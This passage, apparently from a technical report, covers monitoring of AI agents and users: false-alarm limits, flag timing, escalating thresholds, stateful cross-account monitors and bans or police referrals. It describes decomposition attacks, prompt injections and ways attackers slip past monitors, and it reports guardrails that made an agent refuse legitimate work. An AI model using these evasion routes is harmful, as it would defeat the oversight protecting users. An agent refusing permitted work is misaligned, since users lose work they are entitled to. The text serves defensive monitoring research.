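### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

An operator usually cares about how many harmless runs a monitor interrupts, which a false positive rate per step doesn't measure directly. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al.) turns any series of step scores into a test that limits false alarms over the whole run, whatever its length. It is meant for agents that may end with a wrong answer, but it could also work for detecting misuse if an operator had enough labelled runs.

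For each step number, E-valuator trains a simple classifier to estimate from all the scores so far whether the run will fail. It then calculates

evidence = (estimated odds of failure) × (successful runs / failed runs in the training data)

The second factor removes the base rate, leaving the likelihood ratio of the whole series of scores. Because the classifier learns from complete series, the steps don't have to be independent. The boundary comes from past successful runs, as described earlier. On one dataset, stopping runs that crossed the boundary kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

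The limit on false alarms holds only if future runs resemble past ones and there are enough past runs to set the boundary. To be 95% confident that the monitor flags at most 5% of successful runs, an operator needs at least 59 past successful runs. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. An operator can set a boundary with these minimums, but it may be too high to catch many unsuccessful runs.

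In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), one probe on an agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether the agent would carry out a malicious instruction. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Two other monitors, set for a 10% limit, raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. In another setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the system set no threshold.

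A simpler method may do almost as well as E-valuator. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, flagged a run when any score crossed a fixed threshold, chosen to limit false alarms over complete runs. On mathematics problems, E-valuator often caught more wrong solutions, but the fixed threshold raised alarms much earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues, however, had found that E-valuator stopped bad runs sooner than the alternatives they tried. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the runs each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will have a longer average delay.

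The quality of the scores mattered more than how they were combined. With false alarms at about 30%, scores from a specialised checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while scores from the original model's own confidence caught about half. This was true whichever rule was used to turn the scores into alarms.

### Flags that come too early

A monitor can classify whole runs well and still raise its flags at the wrong time. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests the timing of 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In the phishing run described earlier, the window lasts from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

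The benchmark covers decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and prompt injections, in which a malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections. The table shows results for one monitoring model with false alarms limited to 10%. The researchers picked the best threshold separately for each measure.

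| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: runs flagged | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: AUROC | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole history; the purpose of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Whole history; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
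| Quotations picked from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor with the best AUROC on decomposition attacks had the worst timing of the four monitors. Almost all the badly timed flags on these attacks came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. The same monitor performed close to chance on injections. Instructing it to judge what the agent was doing, while still showing it the same history, fixed the problem with injections and improved its timing.

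An early flag is a mistake if it stops the run, because the user loses work before the agent has done anything wrong. If the flag starts a closer check in the background, arriving ten messages early is an advantage. Other measures treat all early flags as successes. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts the share of unsafe runs in which a monitor intervenes before the first hazardous step, so a monitor that flagged every run at the first message would score perfectly on that measure. It would do very badly on false alarms, which *DreamGuard* reports separately.

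Pramod and colleagues also made copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses at the point where it would have started causing harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. An operator who tightened later checks after such a flag would be treating the agent's refusal as a sign of danger. The user's request may still be a reason for suspicion, but that suspicion should attach to the user.

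The exact timing figures are uncertain because one model wrote all the agents' messages and language models marked where harm began in the decomposition attacks. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. Choosing thresholds in advance, as a real operator must, lowered the share of decomposition attacks flagged inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

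### A threshold that never resets

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the steps in harmless runs. After any flag, the operator lowers the threshold for the rest of the run, and the false positive rate rises to 5%. If errors are independent, the chance of another false flag in the next 50 steps is

at the normal threshold: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

at the lowered threshold: 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A harmless run with one false flag will therefore almost certainly get another. Someone who reads the record later will see repeated warnings, but the lowered threshold caused most of them. Over a harmless run of 200 steps, the average number of false flags rises from 2 to about 6.5.

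A rule that stops the agent after several flags makes this worse. Claude Code, for example, hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row. At a 1% false positive rate, three false flags in a row would occur in about 0.02% of harmless 200-step stretches. At 5%, they would occur in about 2.3%, more than 100 times as often.

Ma and colleagues use an extreme version of this rule. Once their defence refuses one message, it refuses every later message in the conversation without examining it. They argue that later messages probably continue the same attack and that judging them afresh would give the attacker more chances. Removing the rule raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 1.6% to 5.2%.

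Ma and colleagues measured false refusals only on single questions, where there are no later messages for a permanent refusal to block. On questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the defence wrongly refused 12% with one model and 19% with another. Ordinary messages should trigger it much less often. But even at a 1% rate, a system that judged each message separately would refuse half a message on average in a harmless conversation of 50 messages. With permanent refusal, it would refuse about 11. They acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use and suggest a way for conversations to recover.

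### Ways to lift suspicion

One remedy is *decay*, which reduces the effect of a flag as time passes. *SPAN* (2025), a system for spotting suspicious behaviour in surveillance video, uses

suspicion = effect of current actions + sum of (effect of each past action × e^(−γ × time since it))

where γ sets how quickly suspicion fades. If γ is 0.069 per step, a flag loses half its effect every ten steps. Decay is easy to apply, but it ignores what happens in the meantime. Ten steps of reading documentation reduce suspicion as much as ten risky commands that all pass inspection, and an attacker can simply wait.

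A better-founded remedy is to cancel the flag once later steps provide enough evidence that the run is harmless. Suppose that at the normal threshold the monitor flags 10% of steps in a harmful run and 1% in a harmless one, and that at the lowered threshold it flags 30% and 5%. The first flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. At the lowered threshold, a step that passes has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, so eight passes in a row cancel the flag, compared with 25 at the normal threshold. The stricter check clears a harmless run sooner because passing it is stronger evidence. Only steps where harmful behavior could have been visible should count.

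The operator can also order a *fresh review* by a second monitor and lower the threshold only if that monitor agrees. The table compares these remedies, assuming the second monitor has 90% sensitivity. The last column shows the chance of another flag if the run is harmful and its next five steps are part of the attack.

| Rule after the first flag | Another flag in 50 harmless steps | Another flag in 5 harmful steps |
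|---|---|---|
| Leave the threshold alone | 39% | 41% |
| Lower it for the rest of the run | 92% | 83% |
| Lower it, with the effect halving every ten steps | 65% | 78% |
| Lower it until eight steps in a row pass | 57% | 83% |
| Lower it only if an independent second monitor agrees | 40% | 79% |
| The same, if the second monitor repeats 20% of false alarms | 50% | 79% |

If an attack continues without a pause, permanent suspicion catches no more of it than suspicion that ends after eight clean steps. Permanent suspicion helps only when the attacker pauses for more than eight steps, and it keeps every harmless run under suspicion after a single false flag. The fresh review causes the fewest extra false alarms and preserves most of the gain, even when the two monitors make some of the same mistakes.

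Under a *cap* on total false alarms, by contrast, an operator who is stricter at some steps must be more lenient at others. Ten steps at a 5% false positive rate have a 40% chance of at least one false flag, about the same as 50 steps at 1%. An operator who wants to keep the total for 50 steps at 39% could apply the 5% rate to the five riskiest and about 0.55% to the other 45. To set such a cap, the operator can apply the complete policy, including its rules for lowering and restoring thresholds, to past harmless runs and count how many it flags. Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure for setting a boundary allows this because it works for any score calculated from the steps so far.

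In Claude Code, the user provides the fresh review. Control returns to the user after repeated blocks, and the user can then approve the pending action. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, this lets the agent carry on automatically. But people may review such requests poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

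Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. Users might also pay more attention to a request that appears only after repeated blocks than to one in a long series. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests carefully. Still, these figures support running a second automatic check first and asking a human only about the cases it can't clear.

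### Long tasks and irreversible steps

Stricter checks on each step can stop a lot of harm but make an agent less useful. *AgentGuard* (2026) gave Claude Code guardrails based on earlier runs that had gone wrong, then tested them on 100 tasks. With the guardrails, the agent handled 63% of adversarial steps correctly, up from 25%. But it completed 42% of harmless work, down from 49%, and refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 cases.

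An interruption does more harm when nobody is there to respond. Anthropic reports that the robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their results in the morning. If a false alarm pauses one of those agents soon after it starts, Nuro may lose most of the night's work. A background check that takes a few seconds would barely disrupt the work. The monitoring system could also block only the suspicious step and let the agent continue, as Claude Code normally does.

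How long an operator can afford to wait depends on whether the next step can be undone. Let u be the chance that a later check will catch a harmful step and reverse it in time. Blocking the step now prevents only the harm that would otherwise remain, so the cut-off for blocking becomes

odds of harm > C / (B × (1 − u))

In the running example, C / B is 1 to 1,000. If a later check would reverse 90% of the harm, the cut-off rises to 1 to 100. A step that the first monitor flags has odds of 1 to 111, which is below that cut-off, so the operator should let it proceed and keep checking. If nothing can reverse the step, u is zero and the cut-off stays at 1 to 1,000, so the operator should block it. Whatever happened earlier in the run, the same flag can justify different responses depending on how much of the harm can be reversed.

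Irreversible steps should get stricter checks even when nothing earlier in the run looked suspicious. These steps include sending private data to an outside address, deleting cloud storage, and overwriting work that has no other copy. Changes to a live service or to access permissions may be reversible, but they can do serious damage before anyone notices. The check on such a step has to finish before the agent acts, while a check on an edit to a local file can run afterwards.

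Claude Code's classifier mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

Better information about a risky step can be more useful than a lower threshold. Claude Code's classifier now sees whether there are unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context of this kind, its miss rate on artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about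 half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

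## Carrying suspicion across a user's sessions and accounts

A monitor that carries nothing over from earlier runs will struggle to catch someone who spreads a harmful task across many of them. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. Their software divided the operation into small jobs that looked like ordinary defensive work and gave them to separate agent sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from those sessions.

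Influence campaigns can be hard to spot from one conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a group of accounts promoting a supposed community of experts in Israel, along with a website of copied academic work. A single flattering post about a research institute would have looked harmless.

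### What the suspicion attaches to

The simplest unit to watch is the account, but several people may share one, a thief may take it over, and one person may hold several. Another option is to watch a *cluster*, a group of similar requests from any number of accounts. Clusters can reveal a connection between accounts that have nothing else in common, but they also include requests from people with honest reasons for asking.

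Suppose a cluster contains 50 requests about one brand of router, each from a different account, and 5 of them belong to an attack. Even if a reviewer is certain that the cluster contains an attack, a randomly chosen request has only a 10% chance of being part of it. By the running example's figures, that is more than enough to justify refusing the request, but banning all 50 senders would punish 45 innocent people.

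Whichever unit a company chooses, it can combine evidence only from requests it can link, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed.

### A monitor that compares requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues built a *stateful monitor*, one that remembers earlier requests when it judges a new one. It works across all of a service's users while they wait for a reply. For each new request, the system goes through four steps:

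1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for conversations with similar content. The system adds the conversation to the cluster with the closest average embedding, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The system adds up the highest few scores in the cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires several earlier conversations to have scored above a minimum.
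4. If the cluster passes both tests, a language model reads the new request next to the most suspicious related conversations and decides whether to allow it. The same review takes place if the new request looks suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

For example, the third step could add a cluster's three highest scores and use a review threshold of 1.5. A cluster with scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 totals 1.65 and gets a review, although none of those conversations would have attracted attention alone. A cluster with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 totals 1.2, which is below the threshold. Adding every score would work badly, because 1,000 ordinary requests scoring 0.01 each would total 10.

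The design is a cascade like those for single outputs, except that a group of requests triggers the more compute-intensive model. Comparing a new request with one average per cluster takes far less computing than comparing it with every stored conversation, so about 99% of requests get a reply almost as quickly as they would with an ordinary monitor.

To test the system, Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks into recorded conversations from coding and web-browsing agents. In each attack, one AI model divided a hacking exercise among several others that were not told its purpose. The comparison monitor used the same language model but checked one conversation at a time. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, which is a generous standard because one refusal may not stop an attack.

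| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

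Memory clearly helps, and the stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its 1.47% false positive rate would be far too high for refusing requests on a large service, because it would wrongly interrupt about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably also much rarer than 1 conversation in 100, so most of the monitor's refusals would be mistakes. It would be more useful for choosing which clusters to check more closely.

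Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The table does not show this directly, because the monitors had different false positive rates at the two traffic levels. The advantage probably shrinks because larger clusters contain more requests that look suspicious by chance. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above 0.5, and three such scores in a cluster trigger a review. If the scores are independent, a harmless cluster of 100 requests has an 8% chance of triggering a review, and a harmless cluster of 1,000 has a 99.7% chance.

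A small cluster of examples can also cause false alarms if the system never clears it out. Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that earlier versions kept ambiguous examples in memory too long, which caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples. Removing duplicates matters because an odd file is still only one piece of evidence if an honest developer submits it ten times.

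The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. People working on a jailbreak tend to try many variations, which end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

### What companies do after repeated flags

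OpenAI's mildest responses to repeated warning signs apply within the chat. The company announced in October 2026 that when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

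People review cases before heavier responses are made. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review, or find that the user broke the rules. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

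Other measures fall between a warning and a ban. Anthropic applies stricter filters to repeat offenders, and OpenAI gives higher-risk accounts a more restrictive version of Astra. Both measures let people keep using the service but limit what they can do with it.

Human review is slow and scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If a company sends such a team more flags without adding reviewers, urgent cases will wait longer, unless the company also gets better at prioritizing them.

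US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI decides for itself when to call the police about threats of violence, and those decisions have led to lawsuits.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

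In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI's systems had detected an account associated with the suspect. OpenAI had banned the account without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that automated systems had found the account and passed it to human reviewers, who saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referral, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive,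 later apologised to the community for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's staff recommended at the time. Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that it knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Some of the suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to contact the police. OpenAI denies this, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

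British Columbia filed its own suit later that month, Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled members of the safety team, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

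If the allegations are true, the monitors and reviewers did their jobs, and the failure was in how their findings were acted on. If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers applied a standard too strict for this case. Neither version suggests that a lower threshold on the automated monitor would have helped, since it had already flagged the account.

The ban shows a problem with treating each response as simply a stronger version of the one before. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT for harm, but it does little about a danger outside ChatGPT. It also stops the company from monitoring the account it had most reason to watch. OpenAI's system for spotting repeat offenders missed the suspect's second account, which the company found only after the suspect's name became public. Until then, any new warning signs on that account would have been treated as the first from an unknown user.

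A single attack is not enough evidence to judge how strict OpenAI's old reporting standard should have been. Judging that also requires knowing how many other people OpenAI had banned over violent conversations, and how many of them went on to hurt someone. A company that reviews its standard only after an attack will see the case it missed but not the people a looser standard would have reported needlessly.

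### When a company does call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing outcomes.

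A Florida case gives some idea of what a referral can lead to. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years of probation with no prison sentence.

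The other case is from Brazil. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

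The Florida log also lacked ChatGPT's replies. Without them, an investigator may find it hard to tell a plan from a story, or to see whether the chatbot encouraged the user. But the police also had messages the man had sent to his former girlfriend, and her description of his behaviour. This evidence came from outside ChatGPT, so it did not have the log's weaknesses.

To see why the choice of standard matters, suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack.

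| Standard for referral | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Looser | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

The company finds ten more planners under the looser standard but also reports 900 more harmless people, or 90 for each extra planner. Many people would accept 90 short police visits to prevent one mass shooting, but far fewer would accept holding 90 harmless people in custody for weeks. The right standard therefore depends partly on what the police do with the company's referrals, which the company doesn't control and which differs between countries.

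American law gives little guidance, so each company has to decide for itself when to report a user. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, notes that the Stored Communications Act lets companies disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. After Tumbler Ridge, companies have a strong incentive to report more, because victims' families can sue over a missed warning, while a person whom police visit needlessly may never learn what prompted the visit.

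### The case against a long memory

A rule that counts flags over many sessions can find persistent misuse that a single flag would not reveal, but it also catches people whose honest work looks suspicious. Suppose the running example's 10,000 users send 100 exchanges each, and the company marks anyone who gets five flags. Ten users send ten harmful exchanges each. Another 100 are security professionals, whose harmless exchanges set off the monitor 10% of the time instead of 1%. The table assumes errors are independent across exchanges.

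| Group | Users | Average flags per user | Users marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing the service | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Security professionals | 100 | 10 | 98 |
| Everyone else | 9,890 | 1 | 34 |

The rule catches everyone who misuses the service, but they are only 7% of the people it marks. Security professionals make up 1% of users and about three quarters of those wrongly marked. Their flags look almost exactly like those of the offenders, so raising the number of flags required would not separate the two groups. Watching the marked users more closely would produce more flags.

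People can also get into trouble for trying to prevent harm. In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user describes losing an account without warning after building a bot to moderate a chat group. The bot's instructions told it to delete sexual content involving children, and the user suspects that a filter mistook the instructions for such content. The user had appealed but not yet received a reply.

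The post also shows that appeals can be a weak safeguard when a ban cuts users off from the evidence they need. After the ban, the user could no longer check whether someone had broken into the account or stolen its access key.

Long memory reduces privacy even for people who are never banned. A company has to keep conversations, or notes about them, for as long as it wants to use them as evidence. Reviewers who look for patterns over time read more of a person's private messages than just the flagged one. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but users still have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Clustering reduces privacy further, because it makes one person's conversation part of the evidence about somebody else.

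Fear of a permanent record may also change what people write. Huxiu suggests that users may censor themselves, so that people who need help hide the thoughts that might have led someone to offer it. Therapists face a similar conflict between confidentiality and the duty to warn a potential victim. If troubled users stop confiding in a chatbot, its operator loses warning signs and the chance to direct those users to help. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

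### Vetting, expiry and stronger proof

One way to avoid wrongly marking people whose legitimate work looks suspicious is to verify who they are and what they do. A flag on a security professional's exchange has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, compared with 90 for an ordinary user's, so the company should give it much less weight. If the rule required 20 flags for vetted professionals instead of five, it would mark about 0.2% of the honest ones, and the number of people wrongly marked in the example would fall from 132 to about 34.

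This leaves a considerable gap, because a vetted professional who sent ten harmful exchanges among 100 would reach 20 flags only about 30% of the time. Verified access therefore works only if vetting keeps most bad actors out, and the company still needs checks that catch a single very dangerous request. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy. A hobbyist or student may have no employer to vouch for them, and a journalist may have good reasons not to give a name.

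Another remedy is to let old flags expire. Without expiry, a fixed limit catches almost everyone who uses the service enough. An ordinary user in the example has a 0.3% chance of getting five flags in 100 harmless exchanges, but a 97% chance over 1,000. If the company restarted the count after every 100 exchanges, the chance of ever reaching five over those 1,000 would be about 3%. Counting exchanges makes more sense than counting days, because an unused account provides no evidence of innocence. Decay over time works poorly within a single run for the same reason.

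Letting flags expire also helps offenders who spread out their harmful requests. Someone who sends one in every 100 exchanges would reach five flags in fewer than 2% of the counting periods. A company can catch more of these offenders by keeping violations that a person has confirmed on record for longer than unchecked flags. Anthropic does something similar with its filters for repeat offenders, which it lifts after a period with few or no violations. Ambiguous flags should expire quickly, because ambiguous examples were the ones that caused problems in Brown and colleagues' tests when they stayed on record.

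Heavier sanctions should also require stronger proof, and the earlier reasoning about refusals and milder responses shows how much. A ban makes sense only if it is better than continuing to serve the user and refusing flagged requests, so the operator should ban when

odds of harm > (extra harm of a ban to an innocent user) / (extra harm that the ban prevents)

Suppose that a user who sent one harmful request will send ten more, and that the monitor will catch nine of them. Banning the user prevents the one that would get through, a benefit of 1,000 units in the running example. If a wrongful ban does as much damage as 2,000 wrongful refusals, a ban is justified only when the odds that the first request was harmful are better than 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, compared with 0.1% for refusing a single reply.

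If two independent monitors flag an exchange, it has a 45% chance of being harmful, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, a human reviewer would have to add evidence that is at least 2.5 times as likely if the exchange is harmful as if it is harmless. If the second monitor repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, the chance is 4%, and the evidence would have to be about 50 times as likely.

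Under the same formula, a police referral doesn't necessarily require the most proof, even though it is the most serious step for the user. A ban often prevents little harm beyond what refusals already prevent, while a timely call to the police may save a life. Suppose a wrongful referral does as much harm as 20,000 wrongful refusals, and a correct one prevents as much harm as a million wrongful refusals would cause. The cut-off is then odds of 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. In that case, a company could be right to report a user whom it has too little evidence to ban. If police tend to arrest first and investigate later, a wrongful referral does much more harm, so the company needs much more proof.

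A reviewer who reads only the flagged conversation will often be misled by whatever misled the monitor. The missing evidence is more likely to come from outside the conversation, such as the user's own explanation, proof of a job, or a record of who logged in. When a ban can wait, a company can restrict the account and ask for that evidence before deciding, instead of waiting for the user to appeal.

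## How an earlier warning affects the judgement of the next checker

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation usually knows that a monitor flagged it. When the reviewer is a language model, an operator can include the earlier verdict in its instructions. The argument for escalation assumes that the later verdict does not already take the warning into account. Telling the checker about the flag can make that assumption false in two ways.

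### Context, double counting and anchoring

A checker may legitimately use an earlier flag if the operator treats the checker's answer as final. Suppose the second monitor in the running example knows that the first one flagged an exchange, finds the text suspicious too, and combines the two facts correctly. It reports a 45% probability of harm, and the operator can act on that number.

The *double counting* described earlier occurs if the operator assumes the 45% is based on the text alone and adjusts it for the flag. This multiplies the odds by 90 a second time and raises the probability to almost 99%. The ban in the earlier example required 67%, so the operator would close the account without enough evidence.

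*Anchoring* occurs when seeing a number or verdict pulls someone's later judgement towards it. Here the flag changes how the checker reads the text. A second monitor that isn't told about the flag clears 9,899 of the harmless exchanges that the first one flagged and 9 of the harmful ones. Suppose that telling it about the flag turns a tenth of the clearances in each group into flags. The second monitor then flags about 1,090 harmless exchanges instead of 100, and about 82 harmful ones instead of 81. The positive predictive value of two flags falls from 45% to 7%, and the likelihood ratio of the second flag falls from 90 to about 8.

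The operator can correct double counting by leaving the flag out of the final sum. Anchoring is harder to correct, because the operator can't tell which of the 1,172 flags came from the text and which came from the news of the earlier flag. Under the values assumed for blocking a reply, anchoring does little damage. The operator gains about 900 units by blocking one more harmful exchange and loses 990 to the extra false blocks, a net loss of about 90. For a ban, the difference between 45% and 7% matters a great deal.

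### Fingerprint examiners and misleading stories

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint examiner David Charlton gave six examiners pairs of prints that they had already judged in casework. Some pairs came with a misleading story, either that the suspect had confessed, which implied a match, or that the suspect had a verified alibi, which implied that the prints did not match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing such a story, which is only four out of 24.

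Fingerprint examiners also change their minds when they are given no story about the case. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* tested examiners under conditions designed to minimise bias, and they repeated about 90% of their own matches and exclusions. The confession experiment involved so few judgements that its 17% rate of changed decisions is hard to distinguish from this baseline of about 10%.

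Another experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron gives stronger evidence. Five examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match years before, and were falsely told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid bombings. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. The sample is tiny, but four changes out of five is far above the baseline. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a later review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

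Some forensic scientists reply that context makes their decisions more accurate, and it can, since a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. William Thompson tested this defence in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence*, using a statistical model fitted to the largest study of examiners' accuracy. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the model shows that an examiner who lowers the threshold for a match because of irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. One reason this can happen is that the court hears about the confession anyway, so an examiner who declares a match partly because of it puts the same evidence before the court twice.

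Context can also change the evidence itself. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes studies in which witnesses who learned of a confession changed their identification to fit it, or stopped supporting an innocent suspect's alibi. Their testimony then depended on the confession, even though it looked independent.

### Looking at the evidence before the context

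Dror's remedy is *linear sequential unmasking*, which he explains in *Biased and Biasing* (2025). The examiner starts with the evidence from the scene before considering the suspect or a theory of what happened. The examiner then receives further information in a fixed order, with the more objective and less biasing items first. A detective, for example, would watch the camera footage before reading the eyewitness statements. The order matters even for information the examiner needs, because relevant facts can also bias judgement. The FBI moved towards a linear procedure partly because an official inquiry found circular reasoning in the Mayfield error.

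A reviewer at an AI company could score an exchange on its own, again after reading the surrounding history, and a third time after seeing the monitor's verdict. The company would keep all the scores, so it could measure how much the verdict changes reviewers' scores and use the score from before they saw it.

When the checker is a language model, the operator has to make separate calls and save each score before revealing more information. Ordering the items within one prompt is not enough, because the model has the whole prompt available before it writes its first word.

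### Reviewers who rarely find anything

Human reviewers also respond to the mix of cases in their queue. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target in a simulated baggage screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

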